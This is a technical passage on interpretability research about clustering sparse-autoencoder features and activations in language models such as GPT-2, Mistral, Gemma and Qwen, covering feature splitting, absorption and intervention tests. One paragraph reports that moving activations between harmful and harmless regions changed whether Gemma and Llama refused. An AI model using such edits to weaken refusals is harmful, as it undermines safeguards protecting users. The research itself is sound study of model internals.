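They tested this on artificial activations, each the sum of four features with known dimensions. When 64 entries could be active at once, a TopK SAE used about 32 entries for a 16-dimensional feature and captured 93% of the feature's variance. When only 32 could be active, it used about 647 entries and captured only 47%. A four-dimensional feature took about 8 entries in both cases. The number of entries allowed to be active therefore affects how finely an SAE divides a feature, separately from the size of its dictionary.

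### Circles of days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used clustering to find multi-dimensional features. They first tested this on artificial data with two circles in planes at right angles. An SAE with 64 entries covered each circle with many directions, and clustering with K = 2 recovered the two planes exactly.

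They then grouped the roughly 25,000 decoder directions of a layer 7 SAE for GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters. They used spectral clustering, which links similar directions in a graph and cuts the graph where the links are weak. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations using only that cluster's directions and plotted the result along its main axes. Of about 500 clusters they looked at, three formed clear circles: the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century.

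Mistral 7B's SAE had 65,536 directions, which made spectral clustering difficult. Engels and colleagues instead linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours, deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters, and they inspected about 2,000 of them. They found the days of the week and the months again, but no other clear cases. The weekday circle had a region for *weekend* between Saturday and Sunday, and the month circle had one for *winter* between December and January.

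The circle of months is unlikely to be due to chance, even though someone who looks through hundreds of plots will find some attractive shapes that are. Twelve items placed in random order around a circle would be in calendar order, in either direction, about once in 20 million tries. For the seven days of the week, it would be once in 360. A more serious alternative explanation is that the circle only reflects which words occur together in text, since theory predicts a circle for the months from those statistics alone.

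Linking finds these circles because it doesn't require every member of a cluster to be similar to every other. If the directions for the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.62 and the farthest pairs have −0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, each day links to the next and all seven end up in one cluster. With a threshold of 0.7, none of the days link, but twelve evenly spaced months, whose neighbours have a cosine of 0.87, still form one cluster, so no single threshold suits every circle. Real weekday entries also share a common direction, which raises all their cosines, so the numbers for Mistral differ from these.

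When Engels and colleagues varied the threshold, low values joined everything into one cluster and high values left every entry on its own. The weekday cluster appeared only at thresholds in between, though that range was fairly wide. Changing the number of neighbours made little difference.

They also tried to find such clusters automatically by giving each two-dimensional plot two scores. The first measures how many points fit into a thin straight band. A high value suggests separate features that are rarely active together, because such features put most points near a line. The second measures how much a point's position on one axis reveals about its position on the other, at the rotation where this is smallest. A circle scores low on the first and high on the second.

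The combined scores ranked days 9th, years 15th and months 28th among the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters. Combining the scores differently put months 105th. The scores narrow the search, but an analyst who read only the top 20 clusters would have missed the months. Engels and colleagues say it is unclear why they found so few interpretable cases. The model may have few of them, the features may need more than two dimensions, or the clustering may miss them.

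### Are clusters smaller than they look?

If many entries share one feature, a cluster should contain more entries than dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi checked this for published SAEs of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They again used spectral clustering for GPT-2 and a cosine threshold of 0.5 for Mistral. For each cluster of more than three entries, they divided the number of entries by the number of principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral.

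These ratios need a baseline, because unrelated directions also score above 1. Five directions at right angles vary equally along four dimensions once their average is subtracted. Capturing 80% of the variance takes all four dimensions, so the ratio is 5/4, or 1.25. The ratio is 1.5 for six directions and stays close to 1.25 for larger groups. A ratio of 1.67 could come from five directions that need three dimensions instead of four, which is a small difference.

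The GPT-2 result is stronger. A cluster of 24 entries with a ratio of 2.18 needs 11 dimensions, while 24 unrelated directions would need 19. But a circle needs only two, so the typical cluster is probably a group of loosely related entries rather than one feature divided among many. Comparing each cluster with a random set of the same size would show how much of either ratio comes from real overlap.

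### Clustering by what fires together

Entries can also be related because they are active in the same texts. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) clustered a dictionary of about 16,000 entries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B in this way, without using the decoder directions. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through the model, divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and counted two entries as co-occurring if both fired somewhere in the same block.

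Entries for *Monday* and *Tuesday* rarely fire on the same token but often fire in the same passage, so counting by block can group them where counting by token would not. Longer blocks pick up broader subjects, so block length also affects the resolution of the clustering.

Li and colleagues compared several measures of co-occurrence. The best match with the decoder directions came from the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

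φ = (*m*₁₁*m*₀₀ − *m*₁₀*m*₀₁) / √(*m*₁ *m*₀ *n*₁ *n*₀)

Here *m*₁₁ is the number of blocks where both entries fire, *m*₀₀ the number where neither does, and *m*₁₀ and *m*₀₁ the numbers where only one does. The terms under the root are the numbers of blocks where each entry fires and where it doesn't. If two entries each fire in 10 of 100 blocks, and in 5 of them together, neither fires in 85 blocks, and φ is (5 × 85 − 5 × 5) / 900 = 0.44. A simpler measure, the share of blocks on which the entries match, would be 0.90 here, but it would be 0.80 even if they never fired together. Entries that rarely fire score high on that measure because neither fires in most blocks.

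With K = 2, spectral clustering separated entries for code and mathematics from entries for English text. With K = 3, it mainly divided the English entries into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

Li and colleagues tested whether entries in the same co-occurrence group also have similar directions. They clustered the same entries by cosine similarity and used adjusted mutual information to measure how well the clusters matched the co-occurrence groups. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the agreement for shuffled labels. They also trained a classifier to predict an entry's co-occurrence group from its direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the accuracy for random directions.

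Chance can't explain either result, but neither figure measures how closely the clusterings agree, because the number of standard deviations also grows with the number of entries. If both clusterings divided 16,384 entries into equal halves, then at 954 standard deviations they would agree on about 64% of the entries, compared with 50% by chance, and their adjusted mutual information would be only about 0.06. Li and colleagues claim agreement only at a coarse enough scale, and the result for a few broad groups can't show that the directions within finer clusters also fire together.

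They also found that decoder directions are spread unevenly over the dimensions. At layer 12, the variance along the *i*th principal axis falls roughly as *i* to the power −0.47, so the first axis has about nine times the variance of the hundredth. At layer 0, the exponent is −0.24 and the ratio is only about three. A null model for clusters of decoder directions should reproduce this uneven spread.

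Li and colleagues also clustered the differences between directions. If *Vienna* minus *Austria* resembles *Bern* minus *Switzerland*, clustering these differences with k-means should produce a cluster for capital cities. They found mostly noise when they tried this with decoder directions. They looked for the cause in the model's early activations and found that the strongest axis among the differences was word length, which separates *Switzerland* from the shorter names.

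Removing this and other distractions with linear discriminant analysis made the clusters much tighter. Some improvement is guaranteed, because the method chooses the axes that best separate labelled groups. An analyst without labels would not know which axes to remove.

### Dictionary size as a second resolution setting

A small SAE dictionary might have one direction for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate directions for commas and question marks. This is called feature splitting. Dictionary size therefore affects how fine the distinctions are, much as the number of clusters, K, does. An analyst who clusters an SAE's directions chooses the level of detail twice, first through the dictionary size and then through K.

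In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Ye and colleagues (2024) studied splitting using vectors that each represent a whole scientific abstract, 272,000 from astrophysics and 153,000 from computer science. They focused on three SAEs for each field, with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 dictionary entries. They matched each entry in a larger dictionary with the entry in a smaller one whose decoder direction had the highest cosine similarity to its own.

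Every entry has a nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary, so this match alone does not show that an entry came from a split. An entry for a subject that the smaller dictionary lacks would also get a parent. Requiring a minimum cosine similarity would remove the weakest matches, but it would add another threshold to choose.

O'Neill and colleagues distinguish splitting from what they call feature families, which exist inside a single dictionary. A family has one broad parent entry that is active often and several narrower child entries that are active less often. O'Neill and colleagues found families by clustering a graph of related entries. Because the parent is in the same dictionary as its children, an analyst doesn't need to train a smaller SAE to see it.

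No dictionary size stood out as the right one in their tests. With a fixed number of active entries, the reconstruction error fell as the dictionary size to the power −0.12 to −0.18, so each doubling lowered the error by 8% to 12%, whatever the starting size. Interpretability, by contrast, was better for smaller dictionaries with fewer active entries, probably because coarse entries are easier to describe. They measured it by having one language model label each entry and another use the label to predict whether the entry would be active on new abstracts.

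### Finer entries and new entries

Larger SAEs can divide the entries of smaller ones and also add entries for concepts the smaller ones lacked, according to earlier work on large language models cited by O'Neill and colleagues. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two cases by moving entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring how well the resulting SAE rebuilds activations, a method called stitching.

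Suppose a small SAE uses an entry for punctuation to rebuild the activation (3, 1, 2) as (3, 0, 0). The squared error is 1 + 4 = 5. A larger SAE has an entry for commas that contributes (3, 1, 0) and an entry for legal text that contributes (0, 0, 2).

| Change to the small SAE | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0, 0) | 5 |
| Add the comma entry | (6, 1, 0) | 13 |
| Replace punctuation with the comma entry | (3, 1, 0) | 4 |
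| Add the legal entry | (3, 0, 2) | 1 |

Adding the comma entry increases the error because the SAE then includes the punctuation part twice. Replacing the punctuation entry with the comma entry reduces the error, so the comma entry is a finer version of the punctuation entry. Adding the legal entry reduces the error without replacing anything, so it is new. Leask and colleagues found both kinds of entry in larger dictionaries.

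A network may represent a feature well even if a small dictionary has no entry for it, and no clustering of that dictionary can recover that feature. By contrast, k-means assigns every vector to a cluster even at K = 2, and raising K only regroups the same vectors.

### Feature absorption

Splitting can also leave gaps in the broad entries that remain, which is called feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has an entry for female names and another for *Lily*. The broad entry should fire on every female name, but it may not fire on *Lily* because the narrow entry already covers it.

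This follows from the same pressure to use few entries. Let *a* be a direction for female names and *c* a direction at right angles to it for what is special about *Lily*. The activation on *Lily* is then *a* + *c*. With separate entries for *a* and *c*, the SAE needs two active entries with a total strength of 2. If the narrow entry's direction is (*a* + *c*)/√2 instead of *c*, one entry with a strength of 1.41 is enough. The SAE then needs the broad entry, *a*, for other names but not for *Lily*.

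Absorption also changes which directions cluster. Without it, the entries for *Lily* and *Mary* might have directions *c*₁ and *c*₂, with a cosine of 0. If both absorb the broad direction, their cosine with each other is 0.5 and their cosine with the broad entry is 0.71. A threshold of 0.6 would join all three through the broad entry. A tight cluster of dictionary entries may therefore be a sign that the broad entry fails to activate on some inputs that have its feature.

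In that case the cluster is more useful than the parent. An analyst who wants to detect female names could count the whole cluster as active when any member is, which would include *Lily*. The team that used HDBSCAN similarly suggested that a cluster in a large dictionary could substitute for one entry in a smaller one, but left open whether the two are equivalent.

Dalili and Mahdavi measured absorption with a test based on the first letters of words. For each letter, the test finds the main entries that detect it, then calculates the percentage of cases in which all of them are inactive while another entry carries much of the letter's representation. The table gives this percentage for SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 with about 120 active entries.

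| Type of SAE | 12,288 entries | 24,576 entries | 49,152 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 14.5 | 22.8 | 17.9 |
| BatchTopK | 28.8 | 21.4 | 16.7 |
| Matryoshka | 33.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |

As dictionary size increased, absorption rose and then fell for TopK and Matryoshka SAEs and fell throughout for BatchTopK, even though larger dictionaries have a greater number of narrow entries that could absorb a broad one. Absorption also depends on the number of active entries. For a Matryoshka SAE with 24,576 entries, it rose from 19% with 60 active entries to 47% with 240.

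### How dictionary size and K interact

K-means on decoder directions gives every entry equal weight, whether it fires constantly or almost never. A subject that the SAE splits into many entries therefore has more influence on the clusters. Suppose one cluster contains 20 entries for time words, in two halves of 10 whose centroids are a squared distance of 0.3 apart. Another contains 4 compass entries and 100 unrelated ones, and the centroids of these two groups are a squared distance of 0.8 apart. By the formula for where the next cluster goes, splitting the time words lowers the k-means objective by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, while separating the compass entries lowers it by 3.1, so the compass entries get their own cluster first.

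Now suppose a larger SAE trained on the same network has 80 time entries with the same spread. Splitting them lowers the clustering objective by 6, so the next cluster goes to the time entries and the compass entries still don't get their own. Two dictionaries of different sizes can therefore give different groups at the same K merely because one splits a subject more finely.

Raising K in proportion to the dictionary's size does not fully solve this. The same K would still be enough for the same broad groups if all the extra entries were finer versions of old ones, but K would have to grow if they were all new. Stitching shows that real dictionaries gain both kinds of entry, so the right adjustment depends on the mix.

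When entries are clustered by a cosine threshold, adding more entries can make a group appear even if the threshold stays the same. It can also join two groups by filling the gap between them. For example, if five entries are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.31, so a threshold of 0.5 leaves them all separate. With seven entries, neighbours have a cosine of 0.62, and the circle becomes one cluster.

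An analyst can check for these effects by clustering SAEs of several sizes, trained on the same activations, at a range of K. A group that appears across sizes is less likely to result from how one SAE divided its dictionary. The number of active entries should stay fixed across sizes. O'Neill and colleagues' three main SAEs used 16, 32 and 64 active entries as their dictionaries grew, so comparing them can't separate the effect of dictionary size from that of the number of active entries.

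### Dictionaries with built-in groups

Dalili and Mahdavi built groups into the SAE instead of clustering a finished dictionary. Their design, SASA, divides the decoder directions into small sets and activates a whole set at a time, so the sparsity rule does not favor spreading one feature over many sets. In the main GPT-2 test, SASA had 4,096 sets of six directions, and 20 sets were active for each token.

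SASA's absorption on the first-letter test was 8.7%, compared with 21.4% for the best ordinary SAE of the same size. In another test, a classifier predicted which member of a family, such as weekdays, was present, using at most six directions chosen for detecting that family. It was right 86% of the time with SASA and 69% with the best ordinary SAE. With up to 24 directions, the figures were 95% and 87%. The smaller gap suggests that ordinary SAEs contain much of the same information but spread it over more directions, which a good clustering might group together. A useful comparison would give the classifier a cluster of ordinary SAE directions in place of single ones.

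SASA rebuilt the activations slightly less well, and its sets were harder to describe with a single label than ordinary entries. The size of the sets is another resolution setting. One set in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons together, whereas Engels and colleagues found separate clusters for days, months and years.

Another design arranges the entries in a tree. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, first show why it is difficult to find parents in a finished dictionary. Under the usual rule, one entry is the parent of another if it is active nearly every time the other is. But an entry that is active on a fifth of all tokens can pass this test for many unrelated entries. In one case, an entry for time expressions such as *today* and *morning* appeared to be the parent of an entry for *Republican* and *Democrat*, because the time entry was weakly active on those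 words.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a linear classifier to detect where the child fires, take its weights as the child's true direction *d*\*, and compute

*S* = min(*d*\* · *d*(child), *d*\* · *d*(parent))

The score is high only if both decoder directions point towards *d*\*. In the *Lily* example, *d*\* is (*a* + *c*)/√2. Separate entries for *a* and *c* each have a cosine of 0.71 with it, so *S* is 0.71. Both conditions are needed. With an absorbed child, *S* is still 0.71, but the parent is inactive on *Lily* and fails the first condition. An unrelated parent that is always active meets the first condition, but its *S* is near 0.

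The Tree SAE lets a child entry fire only when its parent does. It also has to reconstruct the activation from the top level alone, then again as each lower level is added, so broad entries must be useful without their children. Training moves inactive children to parents that leave more error to explain.

On layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs with about 24,000 entries produced more parent-child pairs that met both conditions than TopK, Matryoshka or Matching Pursuit SAEs did. This is partly because the tree guarantees the first condition and the training encourages the second. Better independent evidence is that children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they cover different cases.

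Cao and colleagues also found that Tree and Matryoshka SAEs absorbed less than TopK SAEs. Like Tree SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs require nested parts of the dictionary to each rebuild the activation, but they don't assign parents. In the table above, Dalili and Mahdavi's Matryoshka SAEs absorbed more than their TopK SAEs. The difference may come from the number of active entries, which was 32 to 80 in Cao and colleagues' tests. At 60 active entries and the same dictionary size, Dalili and Mahdavi also found a slightly lower rate of complete absorption for Matryoshka (19%) than for TopK (22%).

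As in ordinary clustering, a tree can't place an entry for French colour words under both French and colours. The strict rule about parents also means that a child whose parent rarely fires gets little training. Tree SAEs end up with more dead entries than other designs, even after the method moves children to different parents.

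## Does the network itself use the groups that clustering finds?

Clusters can look coherent and keep most of the information in the activations even if the network doesn't use them. Suppose the vectors (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) from the earlier example belong to nouns, and (−1, 0.01) and (−1, −0.01) belong to verbs. K-means with K = 2 separates the nouns from the verbs, which makes sense to a reader, and replacing each activation with its centroid keeps 99.99% of the variance. But if the next layer uses only the second entry, the output depends entirely on differences that the centroids average to zero.

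Coherence, preserved information and use by the network therefore need separate evidence.

### Telling clusters from decoys

The researcher who built the tree of clusters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to test whether the clusters were coherent. In each of 500 trials, Gemini received two sets of 20 text snippets, with one token marked in each snippet. One set came from the top-ranked members of a single cluster, and the other contained one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. Gemini had to pick the single-cluster set, so guessing would succeed half the time.

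The judge was right about 97% of the time for clusters and about 79% of the time for the entries of an SAE with 65,536 entries. But the researcher points out that each cluster's top snippets came from a much larger pool. With K = 64, each cluster had about 161,000 candidates, so its top 20 were the best 0.01%. An SAE entry had an average of about 39, so its top 20 included roughly half of everything it fired on. Drawing members at random from both would be a fairer comparison and would also show whether the clusters are coherent away from their centres.

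Accuracy was already close to its ceiling at K = 64 and rose only slightly by K = 2,048, so this test can't help an analyst choose K. The test is also easy to pass without a neural network. If someone sorted the snippets by the marked word, the judge would see the same word 20 times in one set and 20 different words in the other. Taking the decoys from the neighbouring cluster in the tree would make the test harder. It would then show, for example, whether a reader can tell apart the two verb clusters that both contain *is* and *was*.

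### Replacing activations with their clusters

One way to measure preserved information is to replace every activation with its cluster's centroid and calculate the explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (squared error of the replacements) / (squared distance of the activations from their average)

K-means minimizes the sum of squared distances from each point to the center of its cluster. The explained variance is 1 minus that sum at K clusters divided by the sum at K = 1. For the eight animals and plants, it is 50% at K = 2 and 83% at K = 4.

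In an informal experiment on Pythia-70M, another researcher found that k-means with about 4,000 to 16,000 clusters explained 72% to 87% of the variance in two layers. Basic SAEs explain a similar share, and better ones often explain more than 90%. However, an SAE can use many entries to represent each activation, while k-means uses one centroid. Someone who tried to reproduce the Pythia result got only about 60%, and a similar test on GPT-2 with 3,072 clusters gave about 87%.

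Figures like these don't show that the activations form groups. They depend heavily on how evenly the variance is spread over the dimensions. For a Gaussian cloud with equal spread in *d* dimensions, K clusters can explain at most

1 − K^(−2/*d*)

of the variance. With 16,000 clusters and Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, that is only 3.7%. But if three dimensions held 90% of the variance, the same number of clusters could explain almost all of that 90%, although the cloud would still have no groups. The researcher tentatively reported 70% to 85% for random data, in a run nobody had checked. Evenly spread data can't produce that figure, so either the random data had a very uneven spread or the run contained an error. A Gaussian cloud with the same covariances as the activations would be the right comparison.

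Rumbelow made a similar measurement for Exemplar Partitioning with 203 regions at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The explained variance was 0.53 using region means and 0.50 using exemplars. This version keeps one extra number for each activation: how far it extends along its region's direction. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and two centred activations in the region are (3, 1) and (6, −1). The method rebuilds them as (3, 0) and (6, 0), while k-means would rebuild both as the same centroid.

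The 0.53 is not directly comparable with the 72% to 87% from Pythia. The extra number helps Exemplar Partitioning, but k-means had at least 20 times as many clusters and chooses its centroids to minimise squared error. The models also differ, and Gemma's activations have more dimensions than Pythia's.

Rumbelow also measured what the replacements do to the model's predictions, using a cross-entropy score:

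score = (loss with zeros − loss with replacements) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Here "loss with zeros" is the prediction error when zeros replace the activations. The score was 0.52 with region means and 0.46 with exemplars. If the normal loss were 3 and zeros raised it to 13, a score of 0.52 would mean a loss of 7.8, and the model would predict text very badly. The 203 directions preserve some of the information the network uses, but far too little for it to work normally.

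A finer clustering would probably score higher, just as Rumbelow's text classifiers became more accurate with more regions. But a high score wouldn't show that the network itself uses those clusters. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, most types of SAE explained about 70% of the variance but missed nearly all the planted directions. When some planted directions were much more common than others, even the best type recovered only 43% of them, and nearly all of those were among the most common.

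### Patching in a centroid

To test whether the network uses a group, an analyst has to change an activation and see what the network does. The Qwen researcher ran a prompt up to its last token and replaced the activation there, at layer 20, with one that pointed in the direction of a chosen centroid. The new activation was the same distance from the overall average as the original. The model then continued the text with no further changes.

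The researcher published two examples. In one, the prompt was Java code ending in "import java", which the model normally continued with a package from the *java* family. When the researcher patched in the centroid of a cluster for the token *org* in such import lines, the model continued with *.jboss.modules*, as if the last word had been *org*. In the other, the prompt stopped mid-sentence after the word *was*. When the researcher patched in the centroid of a cluster for full stops, the model began a new sentence with a capital letter.

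These examples show that a centroid can substitute for a real activation, even though it is an average. But two examples are too few to estimate a success rate, and they don't show that the boundaries between clusters matter. Patching in the activation of a single real *org* would presumably have had the same effect, and the centroid of a neighbouring cluster might have too. A fuller test would compare the chosen centroid with both of these and with a random direction of the same length.

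Rumbelow included some controls of this kind when she intervened on the regions for harmful and harmless prompts in Gemma and Llama. Moving activations from one kind of region towards the other strongly affected whether the models refused, but only at one of the four layers she tested in each model. At that layer, removing the same number of random directions had no effect, and neither did removing directions from the harmless regions. She notes that the random control is limited because it matches the number of directions but not how much of the activation they remove.

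The effect was weak at the layers where the regions separated the two kinds of prompts most cleanly, so the best layer for finding a group can be a poor one for finding its effect on the output. Cluster membership also did not predict whether the models would answer a harmful prompt. The two models answered 112 of the harmful prompts between them, and 107 of these fell in regions that contained only harmful prompts.

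Rumbelow also tried using the 203 regions to change one attribute of something in the text without changing its other attributes. The score was only 0.06 for changing the chosen attribute and 0.49 for leaving the others unchanged. One direction per region is apparently too coarse for edits like this.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) tests a richer alternative on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, describing each region by a centroid and a few directions along which its members vary. An intervention can move an activation part of the way towards a centroid, or choose a position within the region. The method did better than other unsupervised methods at steering the models and at locating the parts of an activation that affect the output. If positions within a region help to steer a model, the network also uses differences that the cluster label discards.

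### Training a network to use clusters

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) forced networks to work with clusters. They chose parts of a trained network and gave each part a list of vectors called codes, typically 10,000. Whenever one of these parts produces an activation, the network replaces it with the sum of the few codes that have the highest cosine similarity to it. If only one code is allowed per activation, this amounts to replacing the activation with the direction of its cluster. Tamkin and colleagues then trained the codes and the network together.

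The clearest test by Tamkin and colleagues used artificial sequences of two-digit numbers. Each of the 100 numbers could be followed by ten others, all equally likely, and the network read the sequence one digit at a time. With one code allowed, they found some codes that responded to a particular number and others that responded to a particular digit after a particular number. For 500 random pairs, they replaced one number's codes with the other's and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with those for the second number.

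They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and largest when they have no possible outcomes in common. Changing the codes in the feedforward layers (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately) moved the predictions most of the way to those for the new number. For the codes that combined a number and a digit, the match was almost exact. Changing only one of these layers, or only the attention layers, had a much smaller effect, so an analyst who changes a single layer could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use a group.

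Tamkin and colleagues also found that pairs of inputs that shared a code had much more similar next-token probabilities than random pairs did. This is direct evidence that the clusters group inputs the network treats alike.

Most of the 10,000 codes went unused. The first feedforward layer used 11 of them, the second 1,027, the third 943 and the fourth 247. The first layer's codes responded to single digits. The middle layers distinguished numbers and combinations, and the last layer merged inputs that led to similar predictions. The number of clusters in use therefore reflected each layer's role more than the limit the researchers had set.

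However, training had adapted the network to these clusters. The network in the swapping experiment produced a valid next number only 64% of the time, compared with 97% for the original. A version with codes only in its attention layers reached 96%, but only 58% when Tamkin and colleagues trained the codes and left the rest of the network unchanged. In a 24-layer language model, the corresponding accuracies at predicting the next token were 46% and 31%. The original networks evidently relied on differences between members of the same cluster, which the codes discarded.

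Tamkin and colleagues also used codes to change the topic of that language model's writing. They looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some text, and chose by hand those that seemed to follow a topic. Each attention head used eight codes at once, and the researchers replaced either one or all eight. The table shows the percentage of generated texts that mentioned the topic.

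| Topic | No change | One code replaced | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5 | 55 | 75 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Films | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90 |
| Songs | 20 | 32.5 | 85 |

All of these figures are multiples of 2.5%, so each probably comes from about 40 texts. The increases from replacing all the codes are too large to be noise. For films and songs, though, the increase from replacing one code amounts to only five or six texts.

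### Swapping members at several values of K

A more general test would use the original network and real activations. The analyst replaces an activation from cluster A with another member of A and measures how much the next-token probabilities change, then repeats this with a member of a different cluster. If the network treats a cluster's members alike, swaps within the cluster should change the output less than swaps across clusters.

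Whether the network uses the groups needs to be tested at several values of K, the number of clusters. Suppose one network distinguishes birds from fish and trees from flowers, while another uses only the difference between animals and plants. In both networks, swapping two items of the same kind, such as two birds, changes the output by 0.1, and swapping an animal with a plant changes it by 1. Swapping a bird with a fish, or a tree with a flower, changes the output by 0.4 in the first network but only 0.1 in the second.

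| K | Network that uses both distinctions: within / across | Network that uses only animals and plants: within / across |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 / 1.00 | 0.10 / 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.10 / 0.80 | 0.10 / 0.70 |

Going from two clusters to four lowers the change within clusters from 0.30 to 0.10 in the first network but leaves it unchanged in the second, so the second network doesn't use the finer split. The K = 4 row alone doesn't show this difference, because there the two networks look almost the same and both seem to use the four pairs. The Qwen, Gemma and codebook interventions each tested clusters at a single resolution, so they can't detect this kind of difference.

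Swapping whole activations transfers everything they contain, including the surrounding context, which adds noise. A gentler version moves an activation *x* from A to B by adding the difference between the centroids:

*x*′ = *x* − *c*(A) + *c*(B)

This keeps whatever distinguishes *x* from the rest of its cluster. If *x* is an occurrence of *robin* in a French recipe, the result should behave like a word from the other cluster in a French recipe. But the result could also be a vector that the network never produces, so running both versions makes sense.

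Word frequency can distort the results. If A contains common words and B contains rare ones, a swap from A to B puts something unusual into an ordinary sentence, and the output may change a lot regardless of what the words mean. The analyst can avoid this by comparing swaps between words of similar frequency. The analyst also needs to report results for each cluster separately, because averages over randomly chosen tokens mostly reflect punctuation and common words.

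### Random networks and shuffled data

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether coherent results require a trained network. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of them with random weights. A language model described when each of 100 sampled entries per SAE fires, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in new text activated that entry.

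The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave a token a new random vector every time it appeared.

That control suggests why random networks do so well. A random network still gives *dog* the same starting vector in every sentence, and its random layers keep the occurrences of *dog* fairly close together. An SAE can then learn an entry for *dog*, which a language model can easily describe. K-means should find a *dog* cluster for the same reason, so a random copy of Qwen might also do well on the decoy test. The Qwen researcher lists random networks among the checks still to be done.

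Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how many different tokens each entry fires on, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is each token's share of the entry's total activation. An entry that fires only on *north* has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four compass words has an entropy of 2. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, while in random networks it tended to stay low. An analyst could calculate it for clusters in the same way. A cluster that combines different words with the same function is better evidence of learning than one that repeats a single word. High entropy alone isn't enough, because the entries in the control with new random vectors had high entropy without being coherent.

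Comparing a trained network with a random one tests whether the clusters come from learning, but not whether the network uses them. The trained network may rely on its *dog* cluster even if the random network has a similar one.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead put the randomness in the SAE, training it on real activations while keeping some of its parts at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to ordinary ones: 0.87 compared with 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 with 0.72 for predicting labels from single entries, and 0.73 with 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. So even successful edits don't show that an SAE has found the network's own directions.

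One of these designs is not fully random, because it only required each decoder direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. For example, the direction 0.8*r* + 0.6*f*, where *r* is the random start and *f* is a real feature at a right angle to it, meets this requirement and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two such directions with different random starts but the same feature would have a cosine of about 0.36 with each other, so clustering could still find some structure in them.

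As a control that takes less work, Rumbelow randomly reassigned the labels *harmful* and *harmless* while leaving the regions unchanged. Almost no harmful prompts were then in wholly harmful regions, so the regions' small size does not explain the original result. To check whether the prompts' vocabulary explained it, she ran k-means with 161 clusters on counts of their words and word pairs. Only 27% of harmful prompts fell in wholly harmful clusters, compared with 99% to 100% for the tuned models' activations at their best layers.

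An analyst can also shuffle the words within each document before running it through the network. This keeps word frequencies the same but destroys grammar, so any cluster that still appears probably depends on the words themselves and not on how they are used.

### Continuous variables

A network may represent a quantity such as temperature as a position along a line, with no groups. K-means will still cut the line into K segments, and these can pass most of the tests above. With evenly spread points and K = 10, the segments explain 99% of the variance. Each segment looks coherent because it covers a narrow range of temperatures, and patching in its centroid should make the network write about that range.

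Simple swapping of activations doesn't reveal the problem either. Suppose ten activations lie at positions 0 to 9 on a line, and swapping two of them changes the output by the distance between them. K-means with K = 2 gives the clusters 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. Swaps within a cluster change the output by 2 on average, and swaps between clusters change it by 5, so the network appears to use the clusters even though the activations are evenly spaced.

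The solution is to compare pairs that are equally far apart. Swapping 3 with 4 changes the output by 1, and so does swapping 4 with 5, although 4 and 5 are in different clusters, so the boundary has no effect of its own. If the network used the two halves as groups, crossing the boundary would change the output more than an equally long step within a cluster. The same check is useful for random networks, where nearby activations also tend to give similar outputs.

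When clusters are far apart, there may be no close pairs across the boundary to compare. The analyst can then move an activation from one centroid to the other in small steps and look for a sudden change. But next-token probabilities can change suddenly even when the token scores that the model converts into probabilities change steadily. Suppose the second token's score minus the first's rises steadily from −10 at one centroid to 10 at the other. If these are the only likely tokens, the probability of the second is 12% when the activation is 40% of the way across and 88% when it is 60% of the way. A plot of the probabilities would suggest two distinct groups even though the difference in scores rises at a constant rate.
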